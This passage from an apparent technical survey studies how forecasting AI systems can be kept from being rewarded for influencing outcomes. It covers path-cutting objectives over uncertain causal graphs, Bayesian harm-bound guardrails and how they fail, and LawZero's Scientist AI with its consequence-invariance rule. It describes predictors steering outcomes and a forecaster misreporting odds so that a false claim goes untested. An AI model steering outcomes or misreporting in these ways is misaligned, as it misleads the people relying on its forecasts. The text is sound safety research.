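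Measures of graph recovery cannot fill this gap. Ross and Pineau's structure error, for example, counts missing and surplus connections equally. A clinic model that lacks only the arrow from forecast to referrals would have the same error as one with a single surplus arrow that the cut removes, but the retained influence in the true equations would be 0.20 for the first model and zero for the second.

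Researchers know the true equations of the simulators used in these studies, so they could let a system choose its output under a path-cutting objective and then calculate the retained influence directly from those equations.

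## Path-cutting objectives evaluated over many graphs

Researchers have combined several causal graphs to plan robot movements, audit decisions for fairness and advise rejected loan applicants. No published study seems to do the same for a path-cutting objective. The four objectives considered here are therefore constructed by adapting methods from those problems, and the clinic figures are worked examples.

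In the clinic example with the misrouted path, referrals always number four times the extra shifts, so we can't tell from the records which of the two brings in 0.20 extra visits per unit of forecast. The effect runs through referrals in the referral graph, which is the true one, and through staffing in the staffing graph. The designers forbid the path through referrals but permit the one through staffing. Suppose the posterior probability is 0.9 for the referral graph and 0.1 for the staffing graph. Because both graphs fit the records equally well, these figures come essentially from the prior, and more records of the same kind will not change them.

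### A rule that applies to every graph

Each graph has its own paths, so a list of arrows to cut in one graph may be meaningless in another. Designers need a rule about variables instead, such as "no influence through what the public or doctors believe". Farquhar and colleagues' reasons for calling a variable delicate suit this purpose because they don't depend on the graph. For example, the law may forbid deliberate influence on the market price of an asset, or another system may rely on a variable as a measure of performance.

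Let $C_G$ be the forbidden mediators in graph $G$, and let $C_G(f_0)$ be their values under the default forecast. The cut objective and the retained influence in that graph are

$$J_G(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(f,\,Y_{f,\,C_G(f_0)}) \mid G, D\big], \qquad r_G = \frac{d}{df}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{f,\,C_G(f_0)} \mid G, D\big].$$

The default forecast and the score $U$ must be the same for every graph, or the values of $J_G$ are not comparable. As with a single graph, the cautious choice is to permit only named mediators and forbid every other path, including any direct arrow from forecast to visits.

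The same rule can give different results in different graphs. With a default forecast of 100, the average number of visits after the cut is 120 in the referral graph, whatever the forecast $f$ is, so $r_G = 0$. In the staffing graph, the average is $100 + 0.20f$, so $r_G = 0.20$.

### Averaging over the posterior

The most direct way to use a graph posterior is to average the scores:

$$\bar J(f) = \sum_G P(G \mid D)\,J_G(f).$$

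The planner built by Murillo-González and colleagues draws a new mask for every prediction and uses a similar average. In the clinic example, the average retained influence is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$ visits per unit of forecast.

How much harm this does depends on the score. Under the squared error, the best forecast moves only from 120 to 120.3, because any forecast far from 120 has a large error in the referral graph. Even if a forecast of 200 filled every appointment in the staffing graph, and so had a penalty of zero there, its average penalty would be $0.9 \times 6{,}625 \approx 5{,}960$, compared with about 225 for a forecast of 120. The forecast of 200 would score better only if the staffing graph had a probability above about 97%.

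The result is much worse if the score is the number of visits, as when a recommender earns a reward for every click. The average score is then $118 + 0.02f$, and the best forecast is the highest one the agency allows. If that is 300, visits rise from 120 to 220, and 40 of the extra 100 come from referrals. The same forecast would be best if the staffing graph were certain, because averaging divides the incentive by ten but doesn't change which forecast maximises the score. Averaging helps if the score includes a penalty that grows faster as the forecast rises further above the default. With a penalty of $0.0005(f-100)^2$, the best forecast is 20 above the default under the average and 200 above it under the staffing graph alone.

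*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) finds that averaging over graphs can lead to better decisions than choosing one graph when uncertainty is moderate, the best actions differ substantially between graphs, and the losses are sensitive to the difference. If the goal is the lowest expected loss, the clinic average is reasonable, since influence through staffing would be legitimate if the staffing graph were true. But designers who want no reward at all for forbidden influence need a stricter standard.

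An average also hides the disagreement between graphs. *CAFE* (2026) trains a neural network to predict an intervention's outcome for a particular individual, averaged over the posterior on graphs and parameters. It shows that even when the data distribution is known exactly, the graphs compatible with it can leave such an outcome uncertain. A path-cutting objective would need a nested version of this prediction, and its designers would still want to see the predictions for each graph separately.

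### The worst case over a set of graphs

A more cautious objective scores each forecast by the plausible graph in which it does worst:

$$J_{\min}(f) = \min_{G \in \mathcal{S}} J_G(f).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ could be a credible set, formed by adding graphs from most to least probable until their total posterior probability reaches a chosen level. A 95% credible set contains both clinic graphs. If the score is the number of visits, the worst case is $\min(120,\; 100+0.20f)$, which stops rising at the default forecast of 100 because in the referral graph a higher forecast adds no visits that count.

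With the squared error, the best worst-case forecast is 122.2, which is further from 120 than the forecast chosen by averaging. A forecast of 120 would be four too low in the staffing graph, and one of 125 would be five too high in the referral graph. The worst-case error is smallest where the two errors are equal in size, so choosing 122.2 is a hedge against inaccuracy. If the graphs agree about visits under the default and one of them cuts the whole effect, the objective can't reward influence, because no forecast can score better than it would if publishing it changed nothing.

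The protection depends heavily on the level of the credible set. If the posterior were reversed, with 0.9 on the staffing graph and 0.1 on the true one, a 95% set would still contain both graphs. But a 90% set would contain only the staffing graph, and the full incentive of 0.20 would return.

The closest published analogue concerns recourse, which means advising people how to reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a refused mortgage. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data fit both a graph where savings reduce debt and one where debt prevents saving. The least demanding advice under either graph fails under the other, but slightly more demanding advice, to change both savings and debt, works under both. The paper's worst-case algorithm searches for the least demanding action that succeeds in every candidate graph.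 Its graph-weighted algorithm requires success only in graphs that hold a given share of the total weight. This second algorithm counts successes instead of averaging the graphs' outputs, because in an average a large margin in one graph could make up for failure in another.

They tested both on 1,000 simulated people, with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs:

| Requirement | People offered advice | People for whom it worked |
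|---|---|---|
| Success in every graph | 341 | 251 |
| Success in graphs with 80% of the weight | 436 | 184 |

Advice under the looser requirement reached more people but helped fewer. This requirement allowed the advice to fail in four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check inside the fitted models. Advice under the stricter requirement also failed for 90 people, although the true graph was among the candidates. The equations were fitted to only 128 records, and errors in them probably caused many of these failures.

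Adding graphs to the set can also reduce the number of people for whom an algorithm finds advice. In a partly simulated loan study, applicants could not change their savings directly. With four candidate graphs, the worst-case algorithm found advice for 200 of 1,000 applicants. When Li and colleagues added four more graphs, which the data could in principle have ruled out, the number fell to 19. For the graph-weighted algorithm, set to require half of the weight, the number fell only from 225 to 202.

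Finding the worst graph is difficult when there are too many to list. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) uses gradient-based optimisation to bound a causal effect over all the graphs compatible with prior knowledge. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, and the true worst case then lies outside the bounds.

### Cutting every path that might be forbidden

Designers can also keep the ordinary score and cut more paths. Pooling the forbidden mediators from all the plausible graphs would not help here. The pooled list contains alarm and referrals, but referrals don't affect visits in the staffing graph, so holding them at their default leaves the 0.20 unchanged.

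The cut has to follow the disputed effect instead. Let $K$ contain every forbidden mediator, together with every permitted mediator whose effect some other plausible graph assigns to a forbidden path. Staffing is then in $K$, because the referral graph assigns its supposed effect to referrals. The objective holds all of $K$ at default values in every graph:

$$J_K(f) = \sum_{G} P(G \mid D)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(f,\,Y_{f,\,K(f_0)}) \mid G, D\big].$$

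The retained influence is now zero in both graphs, and the best forecast is 120 whatever their probabilities. The table shows the reward per unit of forecast above the default when the score is the number of visits, and the best forecast under squared error. In each pair of figures, the first is for a staffing graph with a probability of 0.1 and the second is for one with a probability of 0.9.

| Objective | Reward per unit | Best forecast |
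|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.02, 0.18 | 120.3, 124.3 |
| Worst case over a 90% set | 0, 0.20 | 120, 125 |
| Worst case over a 95% set | 0, 0 | 122.2, 122.2 |
| Wider cut over a 95% set | 0, 0 | 120, 120 |

*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) takes a similar approach to fairness. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, been different. A predictor is guaranteed to meet this condition if it uses no protected attribute and nothing that a protected attribute affects. Several experts each draw a causal graph, and the method pools the graphs arrow by arrow and removes the protected attributes and all their descendants. The order of these steps matters because a majority vote taken first deletes an arrow that only one expert in three has drawn, and the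 variable it points to may then not be removed.

Pooling whole graphs is also limited by an impossibility theorem, which Zennaro and Ivanovska take from earlier work. With three or more variables, no voting rule can at once accept every possible set of expert graphs, always produce a graph without loops, decide on each arrow separately and avoid copying a single expert. Zennaro and Ivanovska stop deciding on each arrow separately and instead add arrows in order of their distance from the prediction. The theorem doesn't apply to the wider cut, because that method pools only the list of mediators to hold fixed and evaluates each graph separately.

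The wider cut removes legitimate influence and the information that comes with it. If the staffing graph were true, a cut that spared staffing would lead to a forecast of 125 and an average of 132.5 visits. The wider cut would lead to a forecast of 120 and an average of 130 visits, so the average error would grow from 7.5 visits to 10. The loss would be larger if the score also included waiting times, since the forecaster would get no credit for prompting managers to roster more staff.

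Over-cutting gets worse as the set of graphs grows. Suppose each graph independently has a 5% chance of casting doubt on a given permitted path. The probability that the path survives is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$ with 20 graphs and 0.006 with 100. A set large enough to be safe might therefore leave no permitted influence.

### Abstaining when the graphs disagree

Instead of changing the score, designers can refuse to publish when the plausible graphs disagree about retained influence:

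$$\text{publish only if} \quad \max_{G \in \mathcal{S}} r_G - \min_{G \in \mathcal{S}} r_G \le \varepsilon.$$

The difference in the clinic case is 0.20, so a tolerance of 0.05 would block publication. The formula compares only averages, so designers would need a similar test for the variance to catch forecasts that make demand more predictable. They must also decide what happens after an abstention. An unexplained silence could frighten the public too, so the agency might publish last year's figure, clearly labelled as such.

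*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) calls a decision ambiguous if two causal models consistent with the data put the effect of an action on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The data give a lower and an upper bound on the effect, and each bound has its own margin of error. If the threshold lies between the two bounds even after allowing for those margins, more data of the same kind will, with high probability, not settle the decision. The clinic dispute is of this type, so the agency would have to abstain indefinitely or vary staffing independently of the forecast.

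Designers need the spread of $r_G$ across graphs to apply the rule. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) computes a similar spread for fairness measures. It resamples the data, learns an equivalence class of graphs from each sample, and fits a causal model to every graph in each class. It then reports the mean and variance of the fairness measures across all the models. An agency could audit retained influence the same way.

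### Keeping the true graph in the set

The worst case, the wider cut and abstention all rely on the set of graphs containing the true graph or one with the same consequences for the cut. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove conditions under which a Bayesian can count on this. They want to block harmful actions by an AI agent without knowing which theory of the world is true. Each theory gives a probability distribution over everything the system might observe and a probability of harm for each possible action. In the clinic case, harm could mean that a forecast causes more than five extra visits through a forbidden path.

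Their Proposition 3.3 assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that no two theories predict the same observations. Under these assumptions, after enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm probability gives at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. The proposition gives no bound on how much data is enough, and graphs that fit the records equally well violate its second assumption. Suppose the true graph has a posterior probability of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.5, while a rival that fits the records equally well has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.06. The products are 0.050 and 0.054, so the method picks the rival and reports a risk of 6% when the real risk is 50%.

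Their later results drop both assumptions. They rank the theories from most to least probable given the data $D$, and keep

$$\mathcal{I}^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i_n : P(i_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D) \Big\},$$

where $i_n$ is the theory in position $n$. The sum includes the theory itself, although the paper's description in words mentions only the more probable theories. Once one theory fails the test, all those below it fail too, so $\alpha$ acts as a cut-off on the ranking. This differs from a credible set, which fixes the total probability. In the clinic case, $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps both graphs because $0.1 \ge 0.05 \times 1$, but $\alpha = 0.2$ keeps only the more probable one.

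The guarantee rests on a limit to how far the data can mislead a Bayesian. Proposition 4.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability. The proof uses the inverse of that posterior probability, which does not rise on average as data arrive. A quantity that is always positive and never rises on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 follow. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, where $P(i^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at all times, and

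$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in \mathcal{I}^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid i).$$

Suppose the true graph has a prior probability of 0.01, and the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The inverse of the true graph's posterior probability starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, so the threshold $\alpha$ must be below $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. At that threshold, the set can hold up to about 2,000 graphs, and a single alarming one can block a forecast.

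Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A graph with a posterior probability of 0.0005 has a 2.5% chance of appearing among 50 independent draws, and it takes about 6,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. Approximate methods that drop improbable graphs might never find it.

A theory in these propositions includes the parameter values as well as the graph. If the prior probability of 0.01 is spread evenly over 1,000 sets of strengths, each has a prior of 0.00001, and $\alpha$ must be below 0.0000005. Designers can avoid needing such a small $\alpha$ by averaging over the strengths and treating each graph as one theory. The 5% limit then holds on average over the prior for the strengths, but it may not hold for a particular weak influence path.

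In an experiment in the paper, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. There are 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 5% failure probability requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler safeguard that uses the average probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The worst-case safeguard was therefore clearly safer than the simpler one only at settings where it also blocked most useful actions.

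### When the true graph has no prior probability

All these guarantees require realizability, the assumption that the true model has positive prior probability. If its prior is zero, then $\delta P(i^*)$ is zero, and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

The posterior may not even converge in this case. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories with positive prior probability are that it lands heads, say, 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. Every head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior keeps swinging for ever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

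The failure would be harder to see in the clinic case. If no graph on the list contained referrals, the staffing graph would fit the records perfectly and could take nearly all the posterior probability. All four objectives would then keep the full 0.20, because the worst case would equal the ordinary cut in the staffing graph, there would be no grounds for widening the cut to include staffing, and there would be no disagreement to trigger an abstention.

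Designers can make this less likely by adding a catch-all graph with a forbidden direct arrow from forecast to visits, even if they don't know what the arrow stands for. Because staffing has always followed the forecast exactly, the catch-all graph fits the records as well as the staffing graph does, so the records barely change its probability relative to that graph. With a prior of 0.01 and $\alpha$ below 0.0005, it would very probably stay in the set, and all the objectives except the average would respond to it. But the arrow must also have a suitable form, since a linear one would not represent referrals that begin only after a forecast above 150.

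### Confidence sets of graphs

A confidence set doesn't need a prior. The procedure that produces it would include the truth in, say, 95% of repeated datasets, whichever model in an assumed class is true. Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, point out that collections of graphs with high posterior probability depend on the prior and lack this guarantee. In the clinic case, no test can reject one of the two graphs without rejecting the other, so a confidence set that includes the true graph also includes the staffing graph, whereas a 90% credible set would exclude whichever graph the prior disfavoured.

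One way to build a confidence set is to test every candidate and keep those that the data don't reject. *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (2026) does this for Gaussian models by comparing each candidate's likelihood with that of a more general model. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (2023) applies the idea to the order of the variables. Kang and colleagues instead run a standard search many times with random disturbances and build a region that covers the true equivalence class as the sample grows. Designers would still need to evaluate a cut on every graph within each class, because retained influence can differ between graphs in the same class.

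*Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (Strieder and Drton, 2023) tests each possible size of an effect by checking whether any causal ordering of the variables could produce both that effect and the observed data, and keeps every size that passes. The result can be an interval plus an isolated zero, meaning that the effect either has roughly a certain strength or doesn't exist. The method handled up to 12 variables in simulations, and *Dual Likelihood for Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty* (2024) later replaced the numerical search with a closed formula.

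In tests with six variables, their main method included the true effect at least 98% of the time, against a target of 95%. When the arrows were weak, bootstrapping included it only 70–88% of the time. An audit that relies on bootstrapped graphs may therefore understate disagreement about the weak influence paths that designers are likely to miss.

Strieder and Drton also analysed measurements of ten proteins in 853 samples of human immune cells. Their regions included the accepted value for 84 of the 90 possible effects, compared with 66 and 72 for two bootstrap methods. But 67 of the 90 regions contained both zero and non-zero values. If an agency abstained whenever it could not tell whether an effect existed, it would abstain about three quarters of the time on data like these. The analysis assumes equal noise variances, and weaker assumptions would leave more cases unresolved.

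*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (Zhao, 2026) compares intervals that allow for an unknown graph with those of an analyst who knows the graph. In the clinic example, suppose alarm might be either a result of the forecast or a common cause of forecasts and visits, and only the duty rota's effect on the forecast helps to tell these graphs apart. If the rota's effect is weak, the graphs are almost indistinguishable but still imply different effects of the forecast. An honest interval must then span the gap between those effects, however many records there are. Its length relative to the known-graph interval therefore grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. If the weak arrow is instead the one between forecast and alarm, the two graphs imply nearly the same effect and the ratio stays bounded.

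Zhao also proves that the union of all the graphs' separate intervals avoids this growth. For the clinics, the union would be a short range around zero and another around 0.20, while a single interval would include 0.10, which neither graph supports. The separate ranges also give the agency a specific question to investigate.

Confidence sets still assume that the true model belongs to the class they test, but they can sometimes show that it doesn't. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes that if the tests reject every ordering, the resulting empty set can be evidence against the whole class. A posterior alone can't provide this evidence, because its probabilities add up to one even when every graph is wrong. But neither method would expose the missing referrals, because the staffing graph fits the records perfectly.

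## Training designs that rely less on a model of influence

If every plausible graph omits referrals, combining the graphs won't add them. Designers can instead change what training rewards so that a predictor gains nothing by influencing visits, whether or not the path of influence is known. They can also make the forecast conditional or report a set of answers. These designs don't need a complete list of influence paths, but each still depends on some assumption about causes.

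### A predictor trained on fixed records

Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "clinics will have more than 165 visits next week" and returns the probability that it is true. In their 2026 paper on the design, Bengio and colleagues set the training target as the posterior $P_n = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is a prior over causal models and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records. Most text is recorded as a claim that someone made. If a newspaper predicts a surge in visits, the Predictor learns that the newspaper printed this and must infer whether a surge is likely.

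The design separates the Predictor's estimate, $Q$, from the answer the system publishes, $\widetilde{Q}$, and treats publishing as an intervention. Users can therefore ask how many visits would follow if the agency published a forecast of 100, 140 or 200. In the linear clinic example, where visits average $70 + 0.5f$ after a forecast of $f$, the correct answers are 120, 140 and 170.

A separate program, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a value $q$ that remains the prediction once its own effect is taken into account:

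$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ do(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

For average visits, this means solving $f = 70 + 0.5f$, which gives 140, whereas a path-cutting objective gives 120. Scientist AI therefore leaves the forecast's influence on visits in place, but its training is meant never to favour a predictor because of that influence.

Some questions have several self-consistent answers. In the example with 200 appointments, a forecast of either 120 or 200 would come true if published. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that asking a predictor to choose the answer better for humanity brings back the alignment problem that predictors were meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold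 can publish the one with the smallest mismatch.

### Consequence invariance

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. The player can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent training from rewarding this kind of behaviour. Under it, training may penalise the Predictor for predictions about the future that differ from the posterior's, but not for bringing about one future instead of another.

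The training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not reward or rank a predictor based on the consequences, real or predicted, of publishing its answers. A path-cutting objective would violate this requirement because it still rewards forecasts for their effects along permitted paths such as staffing.

The formal definition uses symmetries. Let $\sigma$ be a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that changes nothing in the past and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, $\sigma$ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss after publication. If $\sigma y$ is the relabelled version of statement $y$, a predictor is consequence-invariant when

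$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such $\sigma$ and every pair of statements it can be asked about. A training objective is consequence-invariant if relabelling a predictor leaves its score unchanged. An objective that paid for heads would fail, since swapping heads and tails would change the scores.

The posterior itself passes. The records lie in the past, so $\sigma D_n = D_n$, and because $\sigma$ preserves the prior,

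$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = P_0(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, \sigma D_n) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n) = P_n(y \mid x).$$

A network with random starting weights will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but don't require this of every predictor produced during training.

The main example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so the predictor could steer the number. To steer it towards 5, the predictor would have to push right from both 3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so an invariant predictor must push in opposite directions from 3 and −3. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5, but it can still steer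 it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

A calm winter and a frightened one have different prior probabilities and different patterns of visits, so no relabelling simply swaps them. The formal definition may therefore do little to prevent a preference between them, and preventing it then depends mainly on the informal rule about training signals. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that breaks the informal rule by rewarding particular outcomes also breaks the formal definition, but they leave the exact relation between the two to future work. They add that the formal property is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

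### Causal assumptions that remain

The design still needs three assumptions about the structure of the world:

- At least one correct causal model has positive prior probability. This is realizability again. Bengio and colleagues defend it by allowing any model that a computer program or natural language can express, with a prior that favours short descriptions.
- The published outputs of one version are not among the causes of the records on which that same version trains. Every candidate model lacks such a path by definition. The assumption is safe if the records are complete before publication starts, but false if the system keeps learning from outcomes while it is in use.
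- Every future variable follows an equation that also governs something in the past. If family doctors start referring patients after high forecasts only next winter, the Predictor has to infer this from similar behaviour, such as how doctors responded to earlier health alerts.

The last assumption matters most for predicting influence, because there is no record of how people react to a new system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the training data. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that accurately answering questions of the form "what if you were to output $q$?" is an open problem.

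Suppose the posterior settles on a model that omits referrals, fitted to weeks in which the agency published a forecast of 100. That model predicts $90 + 0.3f$ visits, so the Scaffold publishes about 129, and about 134 people come. The forecast is too low by nearly six visits, but training never rewarded the extra referrals. The same omission did change what training rewarded when designers applied a path-cutting objective to real outcomes.

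### Inspecting the training pipeline

The practical argument for this approach is that a training pipeline is easier to inspect than a society. Whether doctors respond to forecasts depends on thousands of people, but an auditor can use code and logs to check whether last winter's outcomes affected a predictor's score. The auditor can see when the dataset was closed, what the objective contains and how engineers chose among saved versions.

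Bengio and colleagues describe one structure that would make such an audit easier:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D_n) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\, \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big).$$

$Q_{\text{past}}$ contains the Predictor's explanations of the records, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ contains its predictions about what happens after publication. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its input as a constant, so training on predictions about the future cannot alter the explanations of the past. Whether this structure satisfies the formal definition has not yet been analysed.

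An audit would also have to cover purchasing decisions, because an agency that renews its contract with whichever supplier was most accurate last winter selects for influence, even if no supplier's code does.

A predictor might also acquire goals that nothing in the pipeline rewards. In the forum discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating does not produce an agent. The other replies that the best-fitting model may be one that reasons about consequences, because such reasoning is so general. A comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* adds that training only on cases where predictions had no effect may not produce the right incentives in cases where they do have one.

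Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound. They call a predictor dangerous if publishing its answers, even with safeguards, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Then

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by score. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a million and training multiplies it by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. In practice, nobody can calculate either quantity directly.

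They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a system must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share is $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors can be correlated when a predictor's causal graph omits a path. For example, a predictor that hasn't learned about referrals will underestimate the risk of a high forecast every week, so this one omission can produce thousands of matching errors.

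### Feedback from one version to the next

The rule that outputs cannot cause their own training data applies only within one version of a model. Forecasts published by version 1 can affect the records used to train version 2. Bengio and colleagues allow this influence as long as the outcomes enter the later dataset as ordinary observations. They answer the concern that version 1 might try to shape those records by arguing that it was trained on fixed data, so nothing rewarded it for doing so.

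This addresses the worry about version 1's incentives, but version 1's forecasts still affect version 2's training data. If the new records include every published forecast, version 2 can learn from them how forecasts affect visits, provided that the forecasts varied independently of demand. If the records omit the forecasts, version 2 will treat the effects of past forecasts as ordinary demand, and its forecasts can rise gradually with each retraining, as in the earlier example of yearly refitting.

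Choosing between trained predictors can also reintroduce an incentive to influence outcomes. Suppose the agency runs separate predictors in two regions. In one, the forecasts happen to frighten the public, and visits are exactly 200 every week. In the other, people stay calm and visits vary with a standard deviation of 15. The agency then trains a new predictor on each region's records and uses the one with the lower squared error across the whole country. The predictor from the frightened region can have an error of zero, while the other's error can be no lower than 225. The choice therefore favours the series of predictors that frightened people, even though both training runs used only fixed records and neither objective included the consequences of the forecasts.

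The ban on rewarding consequences would exclude this comparison if it were applied to the whole series. An auditor who looked at each run separately could miss the comparison. The theorem covers training a single predictor and gives no bound for a series in which each version changes the next one's data.

### Hazards the posterior does not recognise

Before publishing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, a step that relies entirely on a model of influence. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the answer is published with the odds if it is withheld, and blocks publication if publishing would increase the odds by at least a threshold amount.

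Suppose harm means more than 165 clinic visits in a week, and withholding a forecast means repeating last year's figure of 100. If the agency withholds its forecast, visits average 120 and the chance of harm is about 0.13%. The agency is considering a forecast of 140, and the guardrail blocks any forecast that multiplies the odds of harm by 20 or more.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of harm after a forecast of 140 | Increase in the odds |
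|---|---|---|
| True equations | 4.8% | 37 times |
| Model without referrals | 1.4% | 10 times |
| Posterior with a probability of 0.1 for referrals | 1.7% | 13 times |

Only the true equations would block the forecast. The theorem calculates harm from the posterior rather than the real world, so its measure would not include the 37-fold increase. A Predictor that matched the third row exactly would count as safe if the total increase in risk over all published forecasts, calculated from the posterior, was within the designers' limit.

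Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards. They assume that a system using the exact posterior would stay within the overall limit on harm, and say that designers must check this assumption for each kind of harm. Checking individual forecasts is not enough, because many small increases in risk can add up.

They also reply that an honest posterior represents uncertainty about harmful mechanisms, so the guardrail should take an uncertain hazard into account. The guardrail does so in the table, but averaging reduces the 37-fold increase to 13-fold. The worst-case rule from the 2024 work on harm bounds would use the larger figure if the graph with referrals stayed in its set. Bengio and colleagues instead recommend cautious thresholds and abstention when uncertainty is large. A threshold of 12 would have blocked this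 forecast, but it would also block a larger number of harmless forecasts.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. If the posterior misses a path because the records are poor, that would be an honest mistake, but it could recur every week.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

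A forecaster can avoid predicting how people will react by making the forecast conditional on the reaction. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures for several emissions scenarios. Boeken and colleagues apply the idea to their social-distancing example, in which no single forecast can come true, but a conditional forecast can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

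For this to work, the condition $A$ must separate the forecast $F$ from the outcome $Y$, so that once $A$ is known, the forecast makes no further difference:

$$P(Y \mid A,\ do(F)) = P(Y \mid A).$$

Boeken and colleagues prove that a causal graph guarantees a correct conditional forecast if and only if $A$ blocks every path between $F$ and $Y$ under the standard graphical test of independence. If any path stays open, they can construct a model in which the outcome always contradicts the forecast.

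In the clinic case, the agency could publish a table of expected visits for each level of alarm and referrals. If it has data only on alarm, the figure for an alarm level of 50 changes with retraining. Visits at that level average $100 + 0.20f$, where $f$ is the published figure that doctors read. If the table gives 120, visits average 124. Retraining on that result changes the figure to 124, the next retraining changes it to 124.8, and it approaches 125. If the table also conditioned on referrals, the first retraining would give the right figures and later ones would not change them. Boeken and colleagues prove this in general for conditions that separate the forecast from the outcome and always have some chance of taking each value.

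A complete list of mediators may not be enough either. News of a child's death can raise alarm and also bring people to clinics directly. If alarm is high despite a mild forecast, there has probably been such news, so the forecast helps predict visits even when alarm is known. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that separation may be hard to justify in practice.

Even when the condition separates forecast from outcome, ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonesty. Suppose an agency will run whichever of two campaigns the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Campaign A works half the time and campaign B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the agency chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A works only 20% of the time, the agency chooses B, the expected error falls to 0.19, and the false forecast for A is never tested.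 Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem in every such setting.

One of their solutions rewards the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, plus an accuracy bonus too small to change which decision is best. In the example, success is worth 1 and the campaigns differ by 0.25, so the forecaster cannot gain by steering the agency towards B for a bonus of at most 0.2. This is the opposite of consequence invariance, because the forecaster benefits from good outcomes. If the forecast can affect success by a path that nobody listed, the forecaster is rewarded for that influence too.

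Their other solution scores a forecast by its distance from the distribution that follows it, and ignores how variable that distribution is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ and forecast $f$, the expected squared error is $(p-f)^2 + p(1-p)$. The new score keeps only the first term. From $n$ outcomes with an observed frequency $\hat p$, an unbiased estimate is

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

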